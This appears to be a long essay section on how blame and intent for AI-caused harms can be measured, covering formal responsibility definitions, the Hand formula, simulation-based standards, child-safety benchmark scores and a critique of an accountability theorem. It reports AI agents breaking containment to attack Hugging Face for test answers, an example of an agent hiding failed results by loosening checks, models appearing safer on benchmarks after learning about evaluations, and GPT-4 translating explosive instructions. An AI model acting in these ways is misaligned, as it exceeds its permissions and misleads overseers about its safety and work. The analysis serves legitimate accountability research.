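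### Testing what an AI system intends

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a fault in how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner identify which outcome a person intends. Under the older definition, it is the best outcome the person thinks possible. For example, a video app's algorithm might score points for every minute that people watch. It scores highest when a user falls asleep with the app running, although it cannot make anyone fall asleep. The older definition implies that the algorithm intends people to "watch" in their sleep and does not intend awake users to keep watching. Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended only in situations where the choice of action made a difference to it.

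Ward and colleagues' definition of intention also provides a test that doesn't require looking inside the system. An observer makes an outcome certain and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. If Alice stops watering her plants once they are sure to grow anyway, she was watering them to make them grow. Ward and colleagues prove that the test correctly identifies a system's intentions if the system always does what best serves its goals, even after outcomes are made certain, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

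They apply the test to earlier experiments with a video game in which a player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of the trained system, the system kept running to the right, so it had not been running there to get the coin. A second system, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was.

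Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By their definition, this is evidence that it had intended him to seek help. They also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopping when the user mentioned a banana unprompted but continuing when the user mentioned an apple.

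The test gave a misleading result in a third conversation. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user made the same request and added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until he named the explosive, or that the name made it put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful.

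These conversations illustrate the test but don't show how reliable it is. A sentence that makes an outcome certain also changes the model's input, and language models are sensitive to small changes in text. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers added one sentence to a model's unfinished reasoning, claiming that its second-choice move was correct. The model always switched to that move if its confidence in its first choice had been below 70%, and switched 62.5% of the time even if its confidence had been at least 95%. The added sentence recommended a move outright, unlike the remark about the ambulance, so the experiment doesn't refute the aspirin result, but it does show that behaviour can change for reasons other than a goal being met. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model may take a description of a situation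 as an invitation to play a role.

The banana conversation is better evidence than the aspirin one because it includes a comparison, the apple. Researchers could run a similar test on agents like those in the July incident by telling some of them that their group already had the answers it needed and sending others an irrelevant message of the same length. If only the agents told about the answers called off their attack, the agents had probably been attacking to get the answers. But *Instrumental Choices* (2026) warns that when an agent takes a step that would serve its goal, the cause may be something else, such as misunderstood instructions or habits from training.

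Even a perfect test of this kind would cover only purpose, the highest level of fault in law. Like Duff's test, it treats harm that people foresee but don't aim at as unintended, so a company that was practically certain its agents would hurt someone might not count as intending the harm.

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, notes that a leading textbook calls trying to define it formally "the road to hell". The thesis proposes another definition, based on the highest and lowest probabilities of an agent reaching its goal.

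In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) measure how much a system behaves as if it has intentions. Evaluators score the system from 0 to 4 on five criteria: purpose, foresight, volition, persistence over time and coherence. The average score places it on one of five levels. In their hypothetical example, a system that drafts contracts for a lawyer scores 3.0, the second-highest level, so the lawyer should have to approve important clauses.

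The average can hide what matters most for blame. A system that scored 4 on everything except foresight, and 0 on that, would average 3.2 and get the same level as the contract system, although it would be dangerous in a very different way. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend looking at the separate scores when choosing safeguards, and they call their method a proposal that nobody has yet validated. Its best feature is that a high score is a reason for people to supervise the system more closely, not a reason to blame the system instead of them.

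### When several people act

The degree of blameworthiness can be too low when many people contribute to a harm. Suppose each crew in a fishing fleet expects the others to overfish. One crew's restraint would then hardly improve the chances of saving the fish, so each crew's degree of blameworthiness is near 0, even though together they wipe out the fish. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest first treating the fleet as a single agent, whose degree would be close to 1, and then dividing the blame among the crews.

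For the second step they point to a measure that Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern published in 2004. It gives each person a degree of responsibility of 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other people who would have had to act differently before that person's choice made a difference. If a board approves a dangerous test by 6 votes to 5, each of the six has a degree of 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, each director has a degree of 1/6, because five others would have had to change sides first. The measure therefore makes each director less responsible as more colleagues vote the same way, which is odd.

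Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, returns to the two assassins who shoot the same victim at the same moment. If each is certain that the other will fire, neither raises the probability of death, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives both of them 0. Beckers finds this unacceptable. He holds someone responsible for an outcome if three conditions are met:

- *Control*: the person had control over the action.
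- *Cause*: the action was a cause of the outcome.
- *Knowledge*: the person believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or that it would have left the outcome equally likely but made it less likely that they would be a cause of it.

Under the last part of the knowledge condition, the assassins count as responsible because each could have avoided being one of the killers, even though neither could have saved the victim.

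Beckers puts the probability of the outcome first because of cases like this. A man flips a switch that raises the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100%. Because of how the bomb is wired, this also lowers the chance that he will be a cause of the explosion from 60% to 40%. If responsibility depended only on the chance of being a cause, he could avoid responsibility by making the explosion certain.

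The cause condition requires a definition of causation, and simple definitions fail. If a cause must be something without which the harm would not have happened, then neither of two assassins killed a victim who would have died even if one of them had stayed at home. Halpern's definition handles this case, but when a gang leader orders his gang to join him in shooting someone and they all fire together, it wrongly counts only the leader's action as a cause of the death. Beckers instead requires that the action was a necessary part of a set of facts sufficient for the outcome, and that some alternative action would not have produced the outcome by the same route. Under this definition, the gang members also caused the death.

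For the developer in the hacking test, the 80% matters again under Beckers's cause condition. The developer met the knowledge condition by choosing the riskier option, but if U was 1 or 2, that choice did not cause the break-in and the developer is not responsible for it. Since nobody can observe U, a court could say only that the developer was probably responsible.

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. It is the amount by which an agent's action raises the probability of the outcome, plus α times the amount by which it raises the probability that the agent causes the outcome, where α is a weight he leaves open. Suppose two assassins both fire, and everyone knew beforehand that one had a 90% chance of firing and the other 10%. By shooting, the reliable assassin raises the probability of death from 0.1 to 1, and the hesitant one raises it from 0.9 to 1. Each also raises the probability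 of being a cause of the death from 0 to 1. Their degrees of responsibility are therefore 0.9 + α and 0.1 + α. The reliable assassin is nine times as responsible as the hesitant one if α is 0, but less than twice as responsible if α is 1.

Beckers cites experiments in which people held someone more responsible for a typical action than for an atypical one when either of two actions was enough to cause the outcome, and less responsible when both were needed. His measure predicts both patterns, which is some evidence that it captures how people judge responsibility.

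Beckers assumes that the control condition is met, counting anything an AI system does as under its control as long as its program is running correctly. Matthias's elevator would meet this condition, although Matthias argued that nobody had the right kind of control over it.

### Sorting an AI system's mistakes

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, adapt the degree of blameworthiness to systems in which an AI decides when it is confident and asks a human when it is not. They sort each mistake by whether the human would have made it working alone, and by whether the AI asked for help. They tried the method on chest X-rays that might show pneumonia:

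| Would the human alone have made the mistake? | Did the AI ask for help? | Who is responsible | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | The AI and whoever designed the rule for asking | 73 |
| Yes | No | The AI and whoever designed the rule for asking | 83 |
| Yes | Yes | The human | 2 |

The AI and the designer thus share responsibility for 156 of the 158 mistakes. A stronger image-recognition network stood in for the human doctor and a weaker one for the AI, so the results show how the method works, not how hospitals should divide blame.

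The first row is convincing, because the designer could have prevented those mistakes by making the AI ask more often. The other two are harder to defend. In the second row, asking would have changed nothing, but Qi, Schölkopf and Jin still hold the AI and the designer responsible because they think a responsible AI system should always consider whether a human could help. That judgement about duties doesn't follow from the causal model. In the third row, the human is held responsible for a mistake they weren't able to avoid. A control-based account would excuse them unless they should have been able to read the X-ray.

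The scheme also does not handle well the case of a doctor who would have been right alone but was misled by the AI's suggestion. A real doctor could be misled this way, unlike the network that stood in for the doctor.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin also calculate how blameworthy it is to introduce such a system. In the X-ray study, a standard accuracy score fell from 0.896 with the stand-in doctor working alone to 0.831 with the system. In a second study, GPT-4 replaced one of two people grading school essays. The new grades' agreement with the original ones was 0.478 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so they put blameworthiness at 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. This treats the original human graders as infallible. It also replaces the probability of harm, which the definition requires, with a measure of agreement, so 0.522 is not comparable with the 0.064 from the hacking test.

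### How much the human adds

A doctor who nearly always follows the AI's advice has the final say but may add very little. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much. They use *entropy*, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. The human's share of responsibility is:

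share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally taken, and Y is everything the machine contributed. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before learning Y, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward.

Suppose the canteen company's agent recommends approving half of all orders and rejecting the other half, and the purchasing manager makes the final decision. If she follows 90% of its recommendations of each kind, her share of the responsibility is 47%. If she follows 99%, it is 8%, and if she always follows them, it is 0%.

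Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon that identifies targets and needs an operator's decision. They assume the operator is perfectly rational and knows how good the machine is. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, the share is close to 0, although it can rise to 40–50% when the operator and the designers weigh mistakes very differently. It makes no difference whether the operator must approve each attack or can only stop it, provided there is enough time. Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a human in the loop does not by itself keep the human meaningfully involved.

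That conclusion agrees with the evidence about human supervisors, but the measure is a poor guide to control. A manager who checks every order thoroughly and always agrees with a good agent scores 0, the same as one who signs without reading. A manager who always does the opposite of what the agent recommends also scores 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict her decision. A control-based account would distinguish all three, because it depends on what the manager could have done and why. The measure also requires stable behaviour over many decisions, but developers often update AI agents.

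People's behaviour comes fairly close to the theory. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, ran two laboratory experiments in which participants classified items with the help of an automated system. The predicted shares of responsibility correlated strongly with how much participants actually contributed and with how responsible they felt. The exception was participants who were bad at the task and had a much better system. They relied on it too little and so took on more responsibility than was optimal.

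An average over many decisions is of limited use after a single accident, so Douer and Meyer add two measures for one past event in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023). The first compares what the person should have believed given all the evidence with what they should have believed from the machine's information alone and from their own information alone. The person scores 0 if their own information should have made no difference to their beliefs.

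The second measures how reasonable the person's action was, given what they knew. The best available action scores 1, an action one unit worse scores 0.37, and an action two units worse scores 0.14. The modeller chooses the size of the unit, and halving it would lower the score for the same mistake from 0.37 to 0.14. Even so, this measure is closer to what a court would want to know, because it separates a sensible decision that turned out badly from a careless one.

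If a machine both makes the decision and carries it out, as when a car brakes automatically, Douer and Meyer put the human's contribution at zero. The owner of an AI agent that works while they sleep would therefore always get zero, even if switching it on was reckless. All the responsibility would go to "the system", with no way to divide it between the company that built the agent and the company that deployed it.

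## Whether a measured standard of alignment could settle who is responsible

Under formulas for blame, someone must still decide after the harm what a careful developer would have known and done. A standard set in advance might answer that question. If a developer published how its system should behave, and someone measured how often the system fell short, a court could compare the two without guessing what anyone was thinking.

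### Targets that developers publish

Some developers already publish such targets. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave, "our formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, OpenAI has begun to measure how closely its models follow the Model Spec.

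A target set in advance limits what a developer can later say it intended. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that nobody can observe an intention directly. Unless someone specifies the intention before the event, people can describe almost any harmful result as unintended. For example, OpenAI cannot easily call something ChatGPT does a malfunction if the Model Spec permits it, but if the Model Spec forbids it, OpenAI has good evidence that it intended something else.

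Lawyers have already used OpenAI's Model Spec against the company. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had spent hours a day talking to ChatGPT, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI. In October 2025 they amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards two months before his death by revising the Model Spec to take suicide and self-harm off a list of disallowed content (*OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). The family's lawyers told TIME that the amendment changed their theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages (Ostrovsky, 2025).

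The revision is good evidence that OpenAI changed the rule on purpose, but weaker evidence of what the company wanted to achieve. Anscombe's point about descriptions applies here, because someone can intentionally change a rule about self-harm without intentionally harming anyone. A company might relax such a rule so that its chatbot can listen to a distressed person instead of cutting them off, or to keep people talking. These motives deserve very different judgements, but the published text could be identical either way, so telling them apart would require internal records. The family's case doesn't depend on proving a motive, since the *First Amended Complaint* also includes claims for negligence and strict product liability.

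If courts treat published targets as evidence of intent, developers will also have a reason to publish vaguer targets. Danks and Kirby's proposal to blame the self-driving taxi had the same problem, because it rewarded developers for specifying less.

### The Hand formula

Even a precise target shows only what a developer was aiming for. To judge whether it took enough care, a court also needs to know how large the risk was and what it would have cost to reduce it. Learned Hand, the judge in the case of the tugs without radios, combined these in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. He reasoned that an owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

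B < P × L

Suppose tests show that the canteen company's agent has a 3% chance each year of buying something that makes a child seriously ill. Software that checks ingredients would cut this to 1% and cost $15,000 a year. If the illness would cause a $2 million loss, the software prevents an average of 0.02 × $2,000,000 = $40,000 of harm a year, and the company is negligent if it doesn't buy the software. If the software cost $50,000 a year, the company would not be negligent under the formula, but it might still have to pay under strict liability.

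Courts seldom do this calculation, partly because they seldom have the numbers. A measured failure rate could supply P, the probability of harm. Like the degree of blameworthiness, the formula weighs risk against cost, but it also counts the size of the loss. Somebody therefore has to put a monetary value on a child's illness, which testing the agent can't provide.

The formula doesn't divide fault either. The school cook could have read the label with almost no effort, so the cook may be negligent as well as the company. A court would still have to decide how much of the blame each deserves.

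### Simulating the risk

Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes a way to estimate the risk before anyone gets hurt. An institution simulates its AI system many thousands of times under randomly varied conditions and counts how often the system breaks a rule. It also averages the losses in the worst runs, because a system that does well on average can still occasionally be disastrous. The institution uses the system only if both figures stay below limits it chose beforehand.

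Duffey illustrates the method with two simple strategies, each lasting 20 steps. At every step there is a 2% chance that conditions turn bad, after which they stay bad. In good conditions, the bold strategy earns 1.2 points per step and the cautious one earns 1. Both lose 2 points per step in bad conditions, and the bold strategy loses another 10 when conditions first turn. A run breaks the rule if it ends at −40 points or worse. Duffey simulated each strategy 200,000 times:

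| | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 8.75 | 8.87 |
| Chance of breaking the rule | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of runs | 47.4 | 37.6 |

The cautious strategy breaks the rule only if conditions turn bad at the first step, which has a 2% chance. The bold strategy breaks it if conditions turn bad at any of the first four steps, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%.

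The averages are nearly the same, so a company that looked only at them might honestly believe the strategies were equally good. A company that saw the whole table and still picked the bold strategy would be accepting almost four times the risk for no benefit. The simulation would be proof of conduct close to the legal definition of recklessness.

Duffey also tests human supervisors as part of the system instead of assuming they make it safe. Uber could have used such a test before it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

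The method's results depend heavily on where the limits are set. Duffey rejects the bold strategy without stating a limit, but a limit of 5% would allow only the cautious strategy, 10% would allow both and 1% would allow neither. Duffey calls these limits "institutional decisions", not objective truths. A simulation can therefore show that a company exceeded its own limit, but not that the limit was decent. It can also miss whatever its designers leave out. The care home's software might have passed easily, because nobody would have thought to simulate new mattresses.

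### An index of systems

*Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (Czyszczoń, 2025) proposes a Responsibility Index that classifies AI systems by complexity, autonomy and predictability. Each factor corresponds to duties under the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk. Complex systems need more risk management, autonomous ones more human oversight, and unpredictable ones better records and explanations. A system that is highly autonomous and hard to predict, such as an autonomous weapon, would face the strictest rules.

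Despite its name, the index has no formula and produces no scores, and Czyszczoń says researchers still need to work out the thresholds. Its best use would be to assign duties before an accident. For example, when the canteen company gives its agent the power to pay suppliers, the agent becomes more autonomous and the company should supervise it more closely.

But the index classifies systems without assessing how people use them. If two companies use the same agent and only one checks its orders, the agent is equally complex and unpredictable in both, so a court would still have to examine what each company did.

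### Scores for child safety

The KORA benchmark scores how safely AI models treat children. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports results for models from nine providers in 25 categories of risk. On average, a model failed in nearly half of the scenarios. The median score was 75% for Anthropic's models, 55% for OpenAI's and 13% for Mistral's. Newer models were not always safer. OpenAI's scores rose nearly 40 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 and then lost some of that gain, while scores for xAI's Grok fell about 11 points over three releases.

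Hilbert based his claim that poor scores are commercial choices on KORA's results. OpenAI's score on grooming and manipulation rose from 8% for GPT-4o to 90% for GPT-5.2. This shows that the company could do much better than it did in 2024, but not that it knew how to then.

Another of Herlin's results supports Hilbert's conclusion better. KORA tested every model twice, once normally and once after telling it that it was talking to a child of a certain age. All of them improved when told this, by 26 points on average. Nobody had to retrain anything, so the precaution was available at the time, and B, the burden of taking it in Hand's formula, was close to zero.

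This evidence counts most against companies that build apps for children, because they know who their users are and can add the instruction. The maker of a general chatbot would have to find out which users are children, and would annoy many adults if it treated everyone as a child. The instruction also does not fully solve the problem, since it raised scores for psychological and emotional safety by only 14 points.

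KORA later tested 11 finished apps for *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, and 47% of the 1,144 conversations failed. The apps' settings and policies looked safer than their conversations, which is a reason not to accept a company's written promises as evidence of how much control it has.

KORA produced the 47% by running four conversations on each of 26 risks in every app, with one AI system playing the child and another grading the result. The figure is therefore not the chance that a real child will have a bad conversation. KORA says a low score "points to a risk, not proof of harm to any one ...". Duffey similarly distinguishes finding that a failure is possible from estimating how likely it is. A court could use KORA's results as evidence that a company should have known about a danger, but it could not use 47% as P in the Hand formula. Estimating P would require records of how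 children actually use the apps, which only the companies have. Herlin has asked them to share this data in anonymised form.

### Aligned with what?

As Großmann explains, "misaligned" can mean that a system departed from a target or that its behaviour had bad consequences. The second sense does not help decide who is at fault. Suppose an AI system in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and transformers later did severe damage to society. The system might have done exactly what its users wanted, and nobody could have foreseen the damage. Negligence law avoids this kind of hindsight by judging people on what they could have known when they acted.

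The July attack on Hugging Face shows how much a judgment of alignment depends on the choice of target. METR called it a "misalignment incident" because the agents knew they were exceeding their task. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, replies in effect that the agents kept pursuing their original objective, solving the test, after the containment failed. Both descriptions are accurate, because the agents did what the test rewarded even though OpenAI's staff would have forbidden it.

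OpenAI's responsibility is nearly the same whether or not the agents were following their objective. If they were, the company gave a dangerous objective to skilled hackers, and if they weren't, it failed to contain them.

Großmann argues more broadly that no target can capture human values, because people disagree about them and change their minds, partly under the influence of AI itself. Even narrow targets involve moral choices. Researchers who tried to remove gender bias from a language system decided to break its association between "receptionist" and "female", which they judged a stereotype, but keep the one between "queen" and "female", which they judged part of the word's meaning.

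This is a serious objection to certifying that a system shares human values, but a weaker one to using a standard in court, because a court rarely needs anything so broad. Großmann accepts that people can specify narrow targets, such as restricting an agent to approved actions. "Buy nothing without a full list of ingredients" is a good standard for the canteen company, whatever its customers believe about how to live.

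Großmann also cites proofs that no general procedure can verify whether a sufficiently complex system will meet its target in every situation. That rules out a guarantee, but the law does not usually require one. A carmaker can show that it tested its brakes properly without proving that they will never fail.

### A good score and a responsible person

DeBardeleben has a different objection, which would apply even to a perfect measure. Such a measure would show whether a system will behave well, but accountability concerns what happens when it does not. People who hold authority know they could lose their job or reputation by misusing it, and this influences them before they act. An AI system has no career to lose, and the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off, but DeBardeleben regards this as repair, not accountability.

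In one of DeBardeleben's examples, an agent has to repair a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. It could get the program to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check, which would hide evidence that the physics was wrong. A scientist who knowingly did this would be risking their career, while the agent would only be completing its task. A test might show that the agent takes this shortcut once in a thousand runs, but somebody still has to decide who reviews its changes and who is responsible when it does take the shortcut.

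A good alignment score does not remove the need for other precautions. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported low levels of misaligned behaviour but also warned that their hacking skills could do serious damage without safeguards. It offered the less restricted model, Mythos 5, only to approved users. A company that released such a model to everyone could not defend itself by pointing only to its alignment score, because much of the danger would come from users who wanted to do harm.

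DeBardeleben is right that a score cannot take the place of a responsible person, but it can help identify who that person is. If the institution knew that the agent failed in one run in a thousand and still let it work unreviewed, the score is evidence against whoever made that decision.

### Passing the test

Once the outcome of a lawsuit can depend on a score, developers will try to raise it, and they may do so in ways that do not make the system safer. In KORA's tests, the best predictor of a high score was how often a model told the child to talk to a parent, teacher or other trusted adult. A developer could train its model to add this advice to every answer, which might raise the score, but children would soon learn to ignore the advice.

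Models can also distort a score without anyone planning it. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues, who trained models on texts about how safety evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that familiarity with testing can make a model look safer than it is.

A misleading score could reverse the verdict in the canteen case. Suppose the agent behaves better in tests than at work, so its measured risk is 0.6% a year instead of 3%, and the software appears to reduce it to 0.2%. The expected saving would then appear to be only $8,000, less than the $15,000 cost, and a court applying the Hand formula would excuse a company that should have bought the software.

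Deliberate cheating on a test is evidence of intent. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them, and that software was itself evidence of fraud. If a model learns to recognise tests on its own, its developer has not cheated, but the developer may be negligent if it relies on the test results without checking how the model behaves in ordinary use.

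DeBardeleben recommends that the process proposing an action should not be its only approver and auditor. The same principle is sensible for alignment standards, because a court has little reason to trust a result if the developer writes the target, runs the test and reports the score.

### The Accountability Incompleteness Theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, go further and argue that for some groups of people and AI agents, no method of assigning responsibility to individuals can succeed, however much anyone measures or audits. They published this result, which they call the Accountability Incompleteness Theorem, in April 2026. It concerns how to divide responsibility for an outcome into shares, and it starts from four axioms:

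- *Attributability*: only those whose actions affected the outcome can have a share.
- *Foreseeability bound*: nobody's share can be larger than the probability of the outcome, given what they did and what they knew.
- *Non-vacuity*: at least one share must reach a minimum size.
- *Completeness*: the shares must add up to 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga call this "single-locus" accountability, though any number of people and agents can have shares, as long as each share belongs to an individual and none is left over.

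The theorem applies only where people and agents influence one another in a loop. Suppose the canteen company adds a second agent to plan the menus. The purchasing agent buys whatever the menus need, the purchasing manager reviews the purchases, and the menu agent learns from the manager's decisions.

Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. If these are 0.9 and 0.8 for both canteen agents, each has an autonomy of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. According to the proof, nobody in the loop can then foresee the results of the agents' interaction with a probability above 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. The foreseeability bound therefore limits each share of the responsibility to 0.28. Three such shares add up to at most 0.84, so at least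 16% of the responsibility belongs to no one, which violates completeness.

In a loop with n members, the shares fall short whenever

autonomy > 1 − 1/n

where "autonomy" is that of the least autonomous agent in the loop. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. The contradiction doesn't involve non-vacuity. It also doesn't arise without a loop, for instance when officials review an AI system's drafts and the system receives no feedback from them.

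To check the theorem, Tibebu and Shemtaga generated 3,000 random groups of five people and five agents. A shortfall appeared exactly where they had predicted, but this was almost guaranteed because they calculated the shortfall with the same formula that gives the threshold. They acknowledge that the exercise tests only whether their model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

The result depends heavily on the axioms. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1% chance of hitting a pedestrian, and hits one. Under the foreseeability bound, the driver's share of the responsibility is at most 1%, so at least 99% belongs to nobody, even though the case involves no AI and no loop. The axioms conflict whenever a harm was unlikely, as most accidents are. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this conflict by assuming that below their threshold the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, which is often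 false. To hold someone responsible, lawyers and philosophers usually require that the person could foresee the risk, not that the harm was probable.

A step in the proof also looks mistaken. Its premise is that people have little information about an agent's reasoning, and its conclusion is that they cannot predict the agent's behaviour. But people often predict things they do not understand. If the two canteen agents have ordered too much bread in 95 of the last 100 weeks, the manager can be fairly sure that they will do it again, even if she has no idea why.

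Completeness, the requirement that shares of responsibility add up to 1, is at least as doubtful. If everyone took reasonable care and a child still fell ill, there may be no blame to divide. Even when there is blame, it need not divide into shares, since two assassins can each be fully responsible for one death. Tibebu and Shemtaga support completeness by citing joint and several liability, the rule that lets a victim claim the entire loss from any one of several wrongdoers. But that rule fits cases where each person is fully responsible better than it fits shares that add up to 1.

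The theorem also allows AI agents to have shares of responsibility. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's hospital example, one physician and two agents form a loop with an autonomy of 0.175, which they classify as safely below the threshold. Yet the physician's share cannot exceed 0.825, so the agents must have at least 0.175 between them. Anyone who thinks machines cannot be responsible will therefore find a gap below the threshold too.

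Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the contradiction disappears if a group can be responsible as a whole. This is a large concession, because the members of a loop often belong to one company. The canteen company employs the manager and runs both agents, so a court could hold it responsible without working out anyone's share.

Tibebu and Shemtaga's practical advice is good even if the theorem fails. They suggest preventing agents from adapting to a reviewer within the same round of decisions, because people find it harder to predict agents that keep adjusting to their supervisors' reactions.

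### Which account benefits

A measured standard mostly helps a control-based account, which requires evidence that someone could have made the harm less likely. Comparing failure rates with and without a precaution provides that evidence. KORA's two tests of each model are the best example, because they show what a single added instruction could have prevented. It is easy to establish whether a particular company could have added the instruction without knowing what the company intended.

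A bad score helps an intent-based account assign responsibility when the developer saw it and released the system anyway. Suppose two developers each promise that their chatbots will give dangerous medical advice in no more than 1% of conversations about drugs, and both chatbots do so in 2%. One developer measured the rate before release, and the other didn't. Both had the same power to fix the problem, so a control-based account treats them alike. On an intent-based account, the developer that measured looks worse because it knowingly broke its promise, while the other may have been merely careless.

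That would again reward companies for not finding out, unless lawmakers made the test compulsory.

Matthias thought that knowing how 97% of elevators perform does not help decide who is responsible for one bad delay. He was partly right. A failure rate can show whether it was reasonable to release a system, but not which of the developer, the deployer and the user should have prevented a particular failure. If a chatbot meets a fair standard of one dangerous answer in a million, a company with a billion conversations a week will still give about a thousand people dangerous answers each week. Meeting the standard is evidence that the company was not negligent towards them. The failure rate cannot settle the moral and legal question of whether the company still owes them an explanation or compensation.
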